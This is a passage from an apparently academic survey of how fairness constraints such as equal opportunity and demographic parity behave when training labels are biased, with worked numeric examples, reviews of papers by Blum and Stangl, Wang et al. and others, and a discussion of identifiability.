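One limitation doesn't show up in the model because its population has only two scores. Suppose instead that scores vary continuously and have the same distribution in both groups. As before, group B makes up a share r of the population, and a share ν of its positives are labelled negative. No records are missing.

Within a group, accepting the people with the highest scores achieves a given true positive rate with the fewest observed errors, because they include the fewest negatives. The best fair classifier therefore accepts everyone above a cut in each group. Equal observed true positive rates imply equal actual ones, and since the scores have the same distribution in both groups, both groups must have the same cut, t.

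Now take the people whose score is exactly t. A share 1 − r of them belongs to A and has an observed score of t. The rest belong to B and have an observed score of (1 − ν)t. Their average observed score is

(1 − r)t + r(1 − ν)t = (1 − rν)t

The learner has to accept or reject these people together, and accepting them reduces observed errors when the average is above 1/2. The best common cut is therefore

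t = 1 / (2(1 − rν))

as long as rν is below 1/2. If it is higher, the learner rejects everyone. Setting the two groups' cuts equal in a more general formula by Sharma and Deshpande gives the same result.

| B's share (r) | Flip rate (ν) | B's cut without a constraint | Common cut under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
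| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The correct cutoff is 0.50 in every row, and group A's cutoff would be 0.50 without a constraint. Equal opportunity lowers group B's cutoff a lot but raises A's, and neither ends up at 0.50.

Blum and Stangl's first inequality is a statement about this same cut. With no records missing, its left side simplifies to

2(1 − η)(1 − rν) − 1

which is positive exactly when 1 − η is greater than 1/(2(1 − rν)). In other words, the upper score must lie above the common cut. (The second inequality always holds in this case.) In the worked population the upper score is 0.8 and the cut is 0.571, so the learner accepts the strong files. Recovery is exact only because nobody has a score between 0.5 and 0.571. When B makes up 80% of the population, the cut rises to 0.833, above the upper score, and the learner rejects everyone.

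The remaining loss may still be small. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with r = 1/4 and ν = 1/2.

| | Observed accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Equal opportunity | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Bayes-optimal classifier | 71.9% | 75.0% |

Equal opportunity recovers more than nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. The remaining loss of half a percentage point arises because the learner wrongly rejects people in both groups with scores between 0.5 and 0.571. Three-quarters of these people belong to group A, whose labels were correct.

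### Reweighting instead of a constraint

Blum and Stangl also study a remedy without a fairness constraint. The developer gives each recorded positive in B extra weight, so that B's weighted share of positives matches A's, and then trains in the usual way. If a share q of A's labels is positive, the weight is

Z = (1 − q(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − q))

In the worked population, Z = 3. Group B has 25 recorded positives and 75 recorded negatives, so tripling the weight of the positives balances them. The positives then weigh 60 against 30 for the negatives among B's strong files, and 15 against 45 among its weak files. The learner therefore accepts the strong files and rejects the weak ones, which gives the Bayes-optimal classifier.

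For flips alone, Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting works without any condition on B's size. It also leaves A's cut at 1/2. With continuous scores, the learner accepts someone from B when Z(1 − ν)s is at least 1 − (1 − ν)s. In the example with evenly spread scores, this puts B's cut at exactly 1/2, so reweighting does better than equal opportunity there. But B's cut is exactly 1/2 only because the base rate is 50%. With a base rate of 30% and the same flip rate, it would be 0.58.

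Reweighting has a different weakness because its correction depends on the exact form of the bias. Blum and Stangl give an example in which the features identify every qualified person and a quarter of each group is qualified. Suppose B has 800 members, 200 of them qualified. Half of the qualified members have a negative label, and two-thirds of the unqualified members are missing from the data. That leaves 400 records, of which 100 are positive. This 25% share is the same as in A, so the weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But the labels of B's qualified members are evenly split, so a slightly higher flip rate would make the learner reject them all. Equal opportunity still recovers the right classifier here if A is large enough.

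Both remedies assume that the groups have equal base rates. The theorem's guarantee for equal opportunity requires this, and reweighting treats the whole difference between the groups' recorded shares of positives as error.

### Beyond two scores

Sharma and Deshpande study how much of the theorem holds under weaker assumptions. They treat the constraint as a penalty on the difference between the groups' true positive rates, which turns the problem into finding a score threshold for each group. The constraint then recovers the right classifier only if both thresholds fall in a range of scores that nobody has.

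This approach shows that, in the original model, the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. It also allows the chance that a true label disagrees with the Bayes-optimal decision to vary from person to person, provided it never exceeds some limit δ below 1/2, a condition known as Massart noise. The same inequalities, with δ in place of η, then guarantee recovery. The groups must still have equal base rates, and nobody may have a score between δ and 1 − δ.

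Real populations usually include people in that middle range. For such populations, Sharma and Deshpande compare the fair classifier with one that may decline to decide, with a penalty of δ for each person it sets aside. The best such classifier sets aside everyone with a score between δ and 1 − δ. If it satisfies equal opportunity on the remaining people and the two inequalities hold, the classifier learned from biased data makes the same decisions about those people. It may be wrong about anyone in the middle. In the example with evenly spread scores, δ can be anything below 0.429, so the theorem guarantees the right decision for people with scores below about 0.43 or above about 0.57. It guarantees nothing for the 14% in between, although the learner agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier on half of them.

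Developers also rarely search among all possible classifiers. They may consider only linear rules, for example, and the best linear rule need not be a cut on the score. Sharma and Deshpande prove a version of the result for any family of classifiers whose most accurate member satisfies equal opportunity and is "robust", meaning that it would remain the most accurate after any distortion of the scores up to size ε. With flips alone, their conditions reduce to ε ≥ rν. This fits the derivation above, in which flips multiply the average observed score at the cut by 1 − rν.

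The general theorem covers a much narrower range of flip rates than the original. If B makes up 20% of the population and the best classifier tolerates distortions of up to 5%, the theorem covers flip rates only up to 25%. A developer would also find it hard to verify the robustness condition, which concerns the true scores. Sharma and Deshpande themselves describe such models of bias as too simple to represent real historical and social bias accurately.

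*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) takes a fairness criterion and characterises the biases that enforcing it can overcome, rather than assuming one type of bias and comparing criteria. Its results also give a geometric interpretation of the constants in Blum and Stangl's inequalities.

### Credit scores and income data

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* drops the assumption of equal base rates. The firm in its model sees a single feature, such as a credit score, which rises with the chance of being qualified. When some of B's qualified people have negative labels, classifiers trained under demographic parity or equal opportunity still satisfy those criteria on the true labels, but classifiers trained to equalise false positive rates do not. In all three cases the cut rises for both groups, as in the derivation above, so a classifier can satisfy its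 fairness criterion and still reject too many people in both groups.

A fairness constraint gives the firm more reason to fix errors in B's labels, because those errors now also lose the firm business in A. Without the constraint, they have no effect on decisions about A, so a firm with few customers in B has little reason to fix them.

The first experiment uses FICO credit scores, with repayment rates of 76% for White borrowers and 34% for Black borrowers. Black borrowers make up 12% of the two groups combined. The researchers treated the dataset's repayment probabilities as true, then lowered those of Black borrowers by a constant factor, as label flips would. They assumed a default costs the lender ten times what a repaid loan earns, so an unconstrained lender accepts only people whose chance of repaying is at least 10/11 (about 91%). Any flip rate above 1/11 therefore puts every Black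 applicant below that threshold. The unconstrained lender excluded all Black applicants at fairly low levels of bias, and every fairness constraint prevented this.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity still held on the original data as the bias grew, and the cuts rose less under equal opportunity. The difference in false positive rates reached about 0.04 under the constraint meant to equalise them, compared with less than 0.01 on unbiased data. Equalized odds also appeared to hold, contrary to what the worked population suggests. The researchers attribute this to the dataset, where the requirement of equal true positive rates mainly determined which pairs of cuts still satisfied equalized odds.

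The other two experiments use the census income data, where the disadvantaged group is women, and a German credit dataset, where it is people under 30. The researchers flipped positive labels in the training data and measured how far each constrained classifier violated its own criterion on test data with the original labels. They fitted a straight line to the violation against the level of bias. A slope near zero means that more bias barely changed how well the classifier met its criterion.

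| Constraint | Slope, census data | Slope, German credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | −0.015 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.068 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.187 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.131 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, although equal opportunity performed less well on the German data, perhaps because that dataset is small. The results also support the correction to Blum and Stangl's remark about demographic parity, which was the steadiest criterion on both datasets.

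With biased training labels, some of the constrained classifiers were also more accurate on the original labels than the unconstrained one. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* attributes this to regularisation, meaning the constraint keeps the classifier from fitting the biased training set too closely. That may be part of the explanation, but the usual benefit of regularisation fades as the training set grows, whereas the gain in the worked population persists because it comes from moving B's cut closer to where it should be.

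All three experiments treat the original labels as true and add known errors. They show how the constraints respond to the assumed kind of label flip, but not whether the errors already in such datasets are of that kind.

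## When a fairness constraint on biased labels does harm

If Blum and Stangl's conditions for recovery fail, training with an equal opportunity constraint can produce a classifier that is less accurate on the true labels than one trained without any constraint.

### A population in which everyone is rejected

A second invented population also has 400 people, but half of them belong to group B. The files are less informative than before, with true scores of 0.7 and 0.3. A's labels are correct, but 80% of B's true positives are labelled negative (ν = 0.8).

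| | People | True positives | Recorded positives | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong file | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0.70 |
| A, weak file | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0.30 |
| B, strong file | 100 | 70 | 14 | 0.14 |
| B, weak file | 100 | 30 | 6 | 0.06 |

Without a constraint, the learner accepts A's strong files and rejects everyone in B. Equal opportunity rules this out, so the learner must accept or reject the strong files of both groups together. Accepting them matches 40 more observed labels in A than rejecting them does, but 72 fewer in B, so the learner rejects everyone. Blum and Stangl's theorem predicts this outcome, since the left side of its first inequality is −0.16 here.

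| | Observed accuracy | True accuracy | True accuracy, A | True accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bayes-optimal classifier | 62% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The constraint helps nobody in B, because the learner rejects all of B with or without it. In A, 70 qualified people are rejected who would have been accepted without the constraint. Demographic parity and equalized odds lead to the same result. The measured loss of ten points is also the true loss, so a developer who dismissed it as an effect of biased labels would be wrong.

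With a lower flip rate, the same constraint in the same population is harmless or helpful.

| Flip rate (ν) | True accuracy, no constraint | True accuracy, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.29 to 0.57 | 60% | 70% |
| Above 0.57 | 60% | 50% |

The jump at 0.57 is abrupt because the population has only two scores. If scores are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the common cut rises gradually with the flip rate. At ν = 0.8, equal opportunity still raises true accuracy from 62.5% to 63.9%. At ν = 0.9, it lowers true accuracy to 58.3%. Group B's accuracy rises from 50% to 58.3%, but group A's falls from 75% to 58.3%.

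Developers often allow some difference between the groups instead of requiring exact equality. In the two-score population with ν = 0.8, a tolerance of ten percentage points would let the learner accept one in seven of A's strong files. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, show that even when the labels are correct, gradually tightening the tolerance can switch a person's prediction one way and then back.

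### Errors in both directions

When the only errors are positives recorded as negative, equal opportunity is the same constraint on the observed labels as on the true ones. This no longer holds if some negatives are recorded as positive.

The observed true positive rate is the share of recorded positives whom the classifier accepts. Some of these people are true positives, and the classifier accepts them at its true positive rate, TPR. The others are mislabelled negatives, and it accepts them at its false positive rate, FPR. Within each group,

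observed TPR = TPR × P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1) + FPR × P(Y = 0 | Ỹ = 1)

Sharma and Deshpande prove this formula under the earlier assumption that, within a group, the chance of a label error depends only on the true label.

In the first worked population, B makes up 25% of the people and the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. If 30% of B's positives and 30% of its negatives are mislabelled, B has 50 recorded positives, of whom 35 are truly positive and 15 are not. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts 80% of the 35 and 20% of the 15, or 31 people. Its observed true positive rate is therefore 0.62 in B, compared with 0.80 in A, so a classifier that treats the groups identically appears unfair by 18 percentage points.

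Without a constraint, the learner would still find the Bayes-optimal classifier, because errors that are equally common in both directions leave B's cut at 1/2. Under equal opportunity, the learner has to abandon that classifier. To close the apparent gap with the least loss of accuracy, it accepts about 24 of the 50 people in B with weak files.

| | Observed accuracy | True accuracy | TPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B |
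|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.5% | 80.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | 74.1% | 76.4% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The table shows the true rates. The constraint has created a gap where there was none, and the true loss of accuracy is 3.6 points, compared with a measured loss of 1.4. If the decision is a loan, most of the extra borrowers in B will default. If B made up more than about 54% of the population, satisfying the constraint by rejecting more than a fifth of A's strong files instead would lose less accuracy.

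Demographic parity would do no harm in this example, since the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts half of each group whatever the labels say.

Errors in favour of the advantaged group can have a more perverse effect, making that group appear to be the one treated unfairly. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* considers a past decision-maker who recorded some unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, and concludes that different criteria withstand different kinds of error. The formula above shows why. Suppose that B's labels are correct and that 20% of A's true negatives have positive labels. The Bayes-optimal classifier then accepts 126 of A's 180 recorded positives, a rate of 0.70, compared with 0.80 in B. To close this gap with the least loss of measured accuracy, the learner rejects about six people in B with strong files, roughly five of whom are qualified. Equal false positive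 rates would be the safer criterion here, because everyone recorded as negative really is negative.

### Harm to the group with correct labels

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) argue in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that a fairness constraint on noisy labels can hurt the group whose labels are accurate. They begin with two small tables of invented data.

In the first table, group A has 100 people and group B has 400. Half of each group is qualified, and the features identify every qualified person. A's labels are correct, but 70% of B's unqualified people have positive labels. Wang and colleagues present a rule with a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, measured on the observed labels, which lowers accuracy in A from 100% to 50%. They call it the best rule that satisfies the fairness constraint, but accepting everyone also satisfies the constraint and matches 78% of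 the observed labels, compared with 50% for their rule.

Accepting everyone also leaves A's accuracy at 50%, but in this example the damage comes from sharing a rule with a badly labelled group, not from the constraint. If the learner must use a single rule for both groups, it accepts everyone even without the constraint, because B's false positives outnumber the correct negatives. If it can use a separate rule for each group, it can classify A perfectly, accept everyone in B and still satisfy equal opportunity.

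The second table is better evidence. Group A has 400 people, all correctly labelled. Group B has 600, with a quarter of the qualified people labelled unqualified and a quarter of the unqualified people labelled qualified. Without a constraint, a single rule would classify everyone in A and 83% of B correctly. Under equal opportunity, accuracy falls to 50% in A and stays at 83% in B. The true positive rates are then both 50% when measured on the observed labels, but on the correct labels they are 50% in A and 67% in B. Using a separate rule for each group reduces the harm but does not remove it, because even a perfect classifier has an observed true positive rate of only 75% in B. To match that rate, the learner would reject a quarter of A's qualified people.

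Wang and colleagues then prove a general result for two groups with identical populations, where one group's labels are correct and the other's are wrong equally often for qualified and unqualified people. If a classifier has equal observed true positive rates in the two groups, it must accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. If the classifier's actual true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are each the same in both groups, the observed true positive rate is TPR in the group with correct labels but a weighted average of TPR and FPR in the noisy group. These observed rates are equal only if TPR equals FPR.

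The theorem applies only to a single classifier that behaves identically in both groups. With a separate rule for each group, the learner in the worked population with 30% errors still reached a true accuracy of 76.4%. Allowing a tolerance in the constraint weakens the result only slightly. With a base rate of 50%, 30% errors and a tolerance of two percentage points, TPR could exceed FPR by at most about seven points.

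Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect appears in real data by giving 30% of women in the census income data the wrong label and leaving men's labels unchanged. They trained one classifier without a constraint and another constrained to have equal true positive rates for women and men.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
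| True positive rate | 97.12% | 96.44% | 92.40% | 98.26% |
| False positive rate | 53.35% | 78.11% | 46.81% | 84.32% |
| Accuracy | 91.62% | 88.32% | 80.39% | 72.97% |

Both groups lost accuracy, and the men, whose labels were correct, lost more. The constrained classifier is close to useless, as the theorem predicts. The rates in the table imply that about 89% of women and 69% of men have the positive label, which must mean an income of at most $50,000. Predicting the positive label for everyone would be right for about 89% of women, slightly better than the constrained classifier, and 69% of men, slightly worse. The experiment shows that a plausible-looking procedure can do serious harm, but the researchers chose the label errors, and the positive label is not the outcome people would want.

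A further experiment required equalized odds and varied the share of wrong labels among women from 10% to 40%. The largest difference between the groups' true rates rose from 0.47 percentage points with clean training labels to between 3.8 and 7.2 points. Overall accuracy fell from 83.76% to 79.58% at the highest noise level. Every classifier in this comparison had a constraint, so the results show how label errors affect constrained training, but not how much of the damage an unconstrained classifier would have avoided.

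*GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct labels, cites this work and several other papers as experimental evidence that parity constraints on noisy labels can reduce accuracy for unaffected groups. It then studies label errors whose probability depends on the individual's features. The formula for the observed true positive rate would not hold for such errors, and the apparent gap between groups could be larger or smaller.

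### How large the hidden gap can be

Wang and colleagues also calculate how far a classifier violates equalized odds on the true labels when it satisfies equalized odds on the observed ones. Their formula multiplies the difference between the observed true and false positive rates by the difference between the groups' values of ν⁺.

The proof wrongly assumes that, among people with the same observed label, the classifier accepts those whose true label is positive and those whose true label is negative at the same rate. But the classifier uses features related to the true label, so it accepts those whose true label is positive at a higher rate. The noise model instead implies that, among people with the same true label, acceptance is unrelated to the observed label.

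The correct relation needs two quantities for each group. Let a be the share of recorded positives who are truly negative, and b the share of recorded negatives who are truly positive. Then

TPR = observed TPR + (observed TPR − observed FPR) × a / (1 − a − b)

Suppose that a classifier has an observed true positive rate of 0.62 and an observed false positive rate of 0.38 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds on the data. Group A's labels are all correct, but 30% of group B's positives and 30% of its negatives are mislabelled. Both groups have a base rate of 50%. Measured against the correct labels, the true positive rate is 0.62 in A and 0.80 in B. The gap is 18 points, but the published formula gives 7.2. If the only errors are positives recorded as negative, a is zero and the true positive rates are equal, although the published formula predicts a gap.

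The conclusion that equalized odds on noisy labels can conceal unfairness therefore stands, but the formula can give the wrong size for that unfairness. The same mistake affects a more reassuring theorem in the paper, which says that equalized odds carries over to the true labels if both groups have the same error rates. The theorem also needs equal base rates. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and the labels are wrong for 30% of actual positives and 30% of actual negatives in each group. Measured on the noisy labels, its true positive rate is 0.62 in a group with a base rate of 50%, but only 0.42 in a group with a base rate of 20%.

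### Data corrupted by an adversary

All these examples assume that errors occur at a fixed rate. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies what a learner can guarantee without any such assumption. In its model, an adversary gains control of each record with probability α and can replace that record's features, group and label. The adversary knows the true population and the learning procedure.

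For some families of classifiers, provably no procedure can reliably find a rule that is close to the best in both accuracy and fairness. For any procedure, there is a population and an adversary that make it fail at least half the time. If α is 1% and the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, the chosen classifier can be one percentage point less accurate than the best one and almost 11 points further from demographic parity. With groups of equal size, the fairness gap falls to two points.

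More data does not help. The proof uses two populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of people, and a different classifier is best for each. The adversary adds enough false records of those kinds to make the two datasets look identical. A learner can't tell which population its data came from, so any classifier it chooses is wrong for at least one of them.

In a variant of this construction, the learner chooses a classifier that is as accurate as possible but unnecessarily unfair. Checking accuracy, even on clean data, would not reveal the unfairness. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this case more worrying in practice, especially where privacy rules prevent a company from recording its users' group membership.

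These results depend on the learner having few classifiers to choose from. If these included a rule that accepts everyone, the learner could always be fair, but would lose much accuracy. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give the learner a more useful option, which is to replace the classifier's decision with a weighted coin toss for a random share of people. They then calculate how much accuracy the adversary can make the learner lose, compared with the best fair classifier on the true data.

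| Criterion | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | Does not shrink with α |
| Equal share of positives among accepted people | Does not shrink with α |

Ignoring constant factors, corrupting 1% of the data lowers accuracy by about 1% under demographic parity, which is the same order of loss as without a constraint. Under equal opportunity, the loss can reach about 10%. The worst cases involve a very small group, because a few false records can greatly change its measured rates.

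Equal opportunity is more vulnerable than demographic parity because it depends on an even smaller set of people, the group's recorded positives. Blum and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts 95% of the positives in each group. An adversary can raise the small group's observed rate to 100% by corrupting a few records. To bring it back to 95%, the learner would have to find the false records, which is hard. The learner may lose less accuracy by raising the other group's rate to 100% as well, which means accepting more unqualified people from that group.

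To attack equalized odds, the adversary can make a small group's labels meaningless. If it controls as many records as the group has members, it can copy each member's record with the opposite label. Any classifier's observed true positive rate in that group then equals its observed false positive rate. Equalized odds requires the large group to have the same rates, so the classifier becomes useless there too, even though almost all the labels are correct.

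The good result for demographic parity is only relative to the best classifier that satisfies demographic parity on the true data. That classifier may be much less accurate than the Bayes-optimal one if the groups have different base rates.

Ordinary label errors are rarely targeted this precisely, so these bounds are little help in estimating the harm from a prejudiced manager or an uneven arrest record. They do show that a fairness guarantee needs some assumption about how the data was corrupted. Konstantinov and Lampert call for models of corruption that are broad enough to cover the errors in real data but specific enough to make fair learning possible. They also suggest that strict data collection may be necessary, and point to earlier work in which even a small dataset of verified quality helped.

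## Why biased data alone cannot show which case applies

A developer who knew the flip rate could work out whether a constraint would help or harm. But the records do not contain that rate, and two populations that require opposite decisions can produce identical records.

In the first worked population, 40% of people in B with strong files and 10% of those with weak files have a positive label. The earlier explanation was that the groups are equal and half of B's true positives are labelled negative. But the percentages could be the same if every label were correct and people in B were less likely to repay.

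| | Equal groups, ν = 0.5 | Correct labels, unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| B's observed scores (strong, weak) | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1 |
| B's true scores (strong, weak) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1 |
| B's base rate | 50% | 25% |
| True accuracy, no constraint | 72.5% | 78.75% |
| True accuracy, equal opportunity | 80% | 76.25% |
| Effect of the constraint | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |

The data are the same under both explanations, so the learner chooses the same classifiers, and the constraint adds the same 50 people in B with strong files. Forty of them will repay if the groups are equal, but only 20 will if the labels are correct. The developer measures a 2.5-point loss in accuracy either way.

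### What the records determine

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Suppose that A's labels are correct and that B's only errors are positives recorded as negative, at the same rate ν for every file. The records then identify the product (1 − ν)s for each kind of file, but not ν or the score s separately. The product for B's strong files is 0.4 and a score can't exceed 1, so every value of ν from 0 to 0.6 fits the records perfectly, and no higher value does.

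| Flip rate (ν) | B's true scores (strong, weak) | B's base rate | Effect of equal opportunity on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.10 | 25% | −2.5 points |
| 0.2 | 0.50, 0.13 | 31% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.67, 0.17 | 42% | +4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.80, 0.20 | 50% | +7.5 points |
| 0.6 | 1.00, 0.25 | 63% | +12.5 points |

The records therefore do not determine B's flip rate, true scores or base rate, or the true accuracy of either classifier. They do determine the order of scores within B and the true positive rate of any rule, because flips cancel out of that rate. A developer can thus use them to check whether a rule satisfies equal opportunity, but not whether the constraint improved the predictions. The records cannot show whether a rule satisfies equalized odds, because the false positive rate depends on which case applies. Accepting B's strong files gives a false positive rate of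 0.2 if the groups are equal and 0.4 if the labels are correct.

Under weaker assumptions, the biased data fit more possibilities. If the flip rate can vary with the file, B's weak files might have a true score of 0.6 and its strong files 0.4, with five-sixths of the positives among the weak files mislabelled. The ranking within B would then be wrong too. The measured gap between groups can also be too small or too large. In the image experiments described earlier, it understated the true gap on the celebrity photographs, but *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* also found that it overstated the gap when the faulty outlines were too large.

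The records can rule out some explanations. If identical files have identical true scores in both groups, and the flip rate is uniform, B's observed score must be the same fraction of A's for every kind of file. Here the fraction is one half for both kinds of file. If B's observed scores had been 0.4 and 0.2, no single flip rate would have fitted. But a constant fraction doesn't prove that the groups are equal, because their true scores could also differ by a constant factor.

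The same difficulty arises in research on noisy labels that does not consider groups. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) calls it partial identifiability, and avoids it by assuming that every class has some prototypes, examples that certainly belong to it. In the worked population, this assumption would give B's strong files a true score of 1 and its weak files a true score of 0, which matches neither explanation in the first table. It would also imply that 20% of A's positives and 20% of A's negatives are mislabelled, although all of A's labels are correct.

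Fogliato and colleagues tried two estimators of this kind on the COMPAS data. The first assumes that the features identify every reoffender, and it implied that 54–55% of White reoffenders and 42–44% of Black reoffenders had escaped rearrest. The second assumes only that some people are certain to reoffend, and it put these shares at 12–18% and 7–12%. The researchers attribute these results to the models' poor performance and to assumptions that probably do not hold. If nobody is certain to reoffend, the second estimator gives only an upper limit on the flip rate.

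### Facts that would break the tie

The most direct remedy is an audit, in which someone establishes the true labels of a few people. The best people to check are the 30 in B with strong files and negative labels. Of these, 20 are truly positive if the groups are equal, and none are if the labels are correct. In the equal-groups case, an auditor who checks five at random will find at least one true positive more than 99% of the time. If any flip rate is possible, the auditor has to find out whether more than one in six of the 30 are truly positive, the level above which the constraint helps. If the share is close to one in six, this would take a much larger audit. An audit is possible when doctors can re-examine patients, but not when the true labels depend on offences that never came to light.

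A second, independent measure can also show which case applies. Suppose another record picks up 60% of true positives, whatever the first record shows, and never marks a true negative as positive. If the groups are equal, it will find 24 of the 40 true positives among B's strong files, including 12 that the first record missed. If the labels are correct, it will find 12 of the 20, all of them already recorded. The developer doesn't need to know the 60% rate in advance, because it can be estimated from the overlap between the records. In the equal-groups case, the second record finds 12 of the first record's 20 positives, which suggests that it catches 60% of all true positives. Its 24 finds therefore suggest a total of 40.

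This calculation fails if both records tend to miss the same people, as two records that depend on the same police force might. It also fails if the second record can contain false positives, because the 12 extra finds might be mistakes. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, proves that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates for a given kind of example. Two yes-or-no labels are too few because they yield three independent proportions for five unknowns (the score and two error rates for each label). Three labels yield seven proportions for seven unknowns. If the error rates are the same for strong and weak files, two labels are generally enough, because the two kinds of file yield six proportions for six unknowns.

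Random assignment helps when the labels are human verdicts. An experimenter can attach a group to each file at random, so that the files in the two groups are equally good on average and any gap in the verdicts must come from the evaluators. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026), which studies when biased decisions reveal the decisions people deserved, applies its methods to a well-known experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names to résumés. Such an experiment shows that evaluators respond to group, but not that real applicants from the two groups are equally qualified, because evaluators who mark one group down because of a real average difference would also produce a gap.

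A bound on the flip rate is enough to show which case applies if it puts the rate on one side of the break-even point, which is 0.2 in the worked population. If outside research showed that at least 30% of B's positives go unrecorded, the developer would know that equal opportunity improves accuracy, but not by how much. Better features can give an upper bound. If a new feature picked out some people in B with an observed score of 0.9, a uniform flip rate could be at most 0.1, and the equal-groups explanation would be false.

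### Construct space and observed space

Developers who lack such facts have to make assumptions. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes these assumptions in terms of two spaces. The construct space contains the qualities the decision-maker would like to base a decision on, and the observed space contains the available measurements. For example, a college may want students with grit but have only scores from a survey in which applicants rate themselves. Each space has a distance that measures how similar two people are, so comparing distances across the two spaces shows how much the measurements distort.

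"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the distance between any two people is nearly the same in both spaces. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, even if their measurements differ. In the worked population, the correct-labels explanation corresponds to the first assumption and the equal-groups explanation to the second. Friedler and colleagues write mainly about features, but *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) restates both assumptions for the outcome and points out that they contradict each other whenever recorded outcomes differ between groups.

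Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different method. If the measurements are faithful, a rule that gives similar decisions to people with similar data also treats truly similar people similarly. This requires a graded decision, such as a score, because any yes-or-no cutoff separates some people who are almost identical. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives both groups similar decisions overall does not discriminate.

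Each method fails when the other's assumption holds. If the groups really differ, equalising decisions between them gives people in the better-qualified group worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group. If the measurements exaggerate the difference between the groups, treating people according to their data makes the decisions reflect that exaggeration.

Many populations satisfy neither assumption, as the flip rates between 0 and 0.5 in the table above illustrate. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) links demographic parity to "we're all equal" and equalized odds to "what you see is what you get". For cases in between, it proposes a test with an adjustable parameter, α, whose value should come from social research and public dialogue because the dataset cannot determine it.

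"We're all equal" also has two readings, which Friedler and colleagues combine in one axiom because the mathematics is the same. It can mean that the groups have equal ability, or that decision-makers should treat them as equal even if they don't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The readings have different consequences for accuracy. If the labels are correct, a lender who adopts the moral reading will still see 30 of the 50 extra borrowers default. Accepting those defaults may be worthwhile, but the lender can't expect the constraint to improve its predictions.

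### When one group's features are less informative

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues assume that the labels are correct. Their diagnosis is that the features are less informative for the disadvantaged group, perhaps because of historic differences in opportunity.

In the paper's example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, and unqualified people average 0 in A and 1 in B. The most accurate cutoff is the midpoint of the two averages, which is 2 in A and 2.5 in B. (The paper gives 1.5 for B, apparently a slip.) These cutoffs reject 2.3% of qualified people in A and 6.7% in B, so they violate equal opportunity. Lowering B's cutoff to 2 would satisfy it without changing decisions in A.

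| Rule for B | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate cut | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |
| Equal opportunity, with a second feature | 2.3% | 12.3% | 92.7% |

The loss of 2.4 points in the second row is real, since every label is correct. In the third row, the college remedies it by also measuring a second feature, which averages 2 for qualified people in B and 1 for unqualified people. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature improves separation exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. They answer the objection that this burdens disadvantaged people by arguing that applicants usually want the chance to supply more information, for instance in an interview, and that an institution can ask everyone for it. This argument suits hiring and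 medicine better than criminal justice, because defendants are not applicants.

Flipped labels can make features look uninformative. In the worked population, 20% of A's recorded negatives have strong files, compared with 40% of B's, so B's files seem to separate the two classes less well. If the labels are correct, they do, and better features are the right remedy. If the groups are equal, the files are equally informative in both, and the apparent difference comes from mislabelled positives. Even a perfect feature could not raise anyone's observed score in B above 0.5 in that case, because half of the true positives would still have negative labels. A developer who measures separability on the recorded labels can't tell whether better features are the right remedy.

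### Bounds under assumed label error

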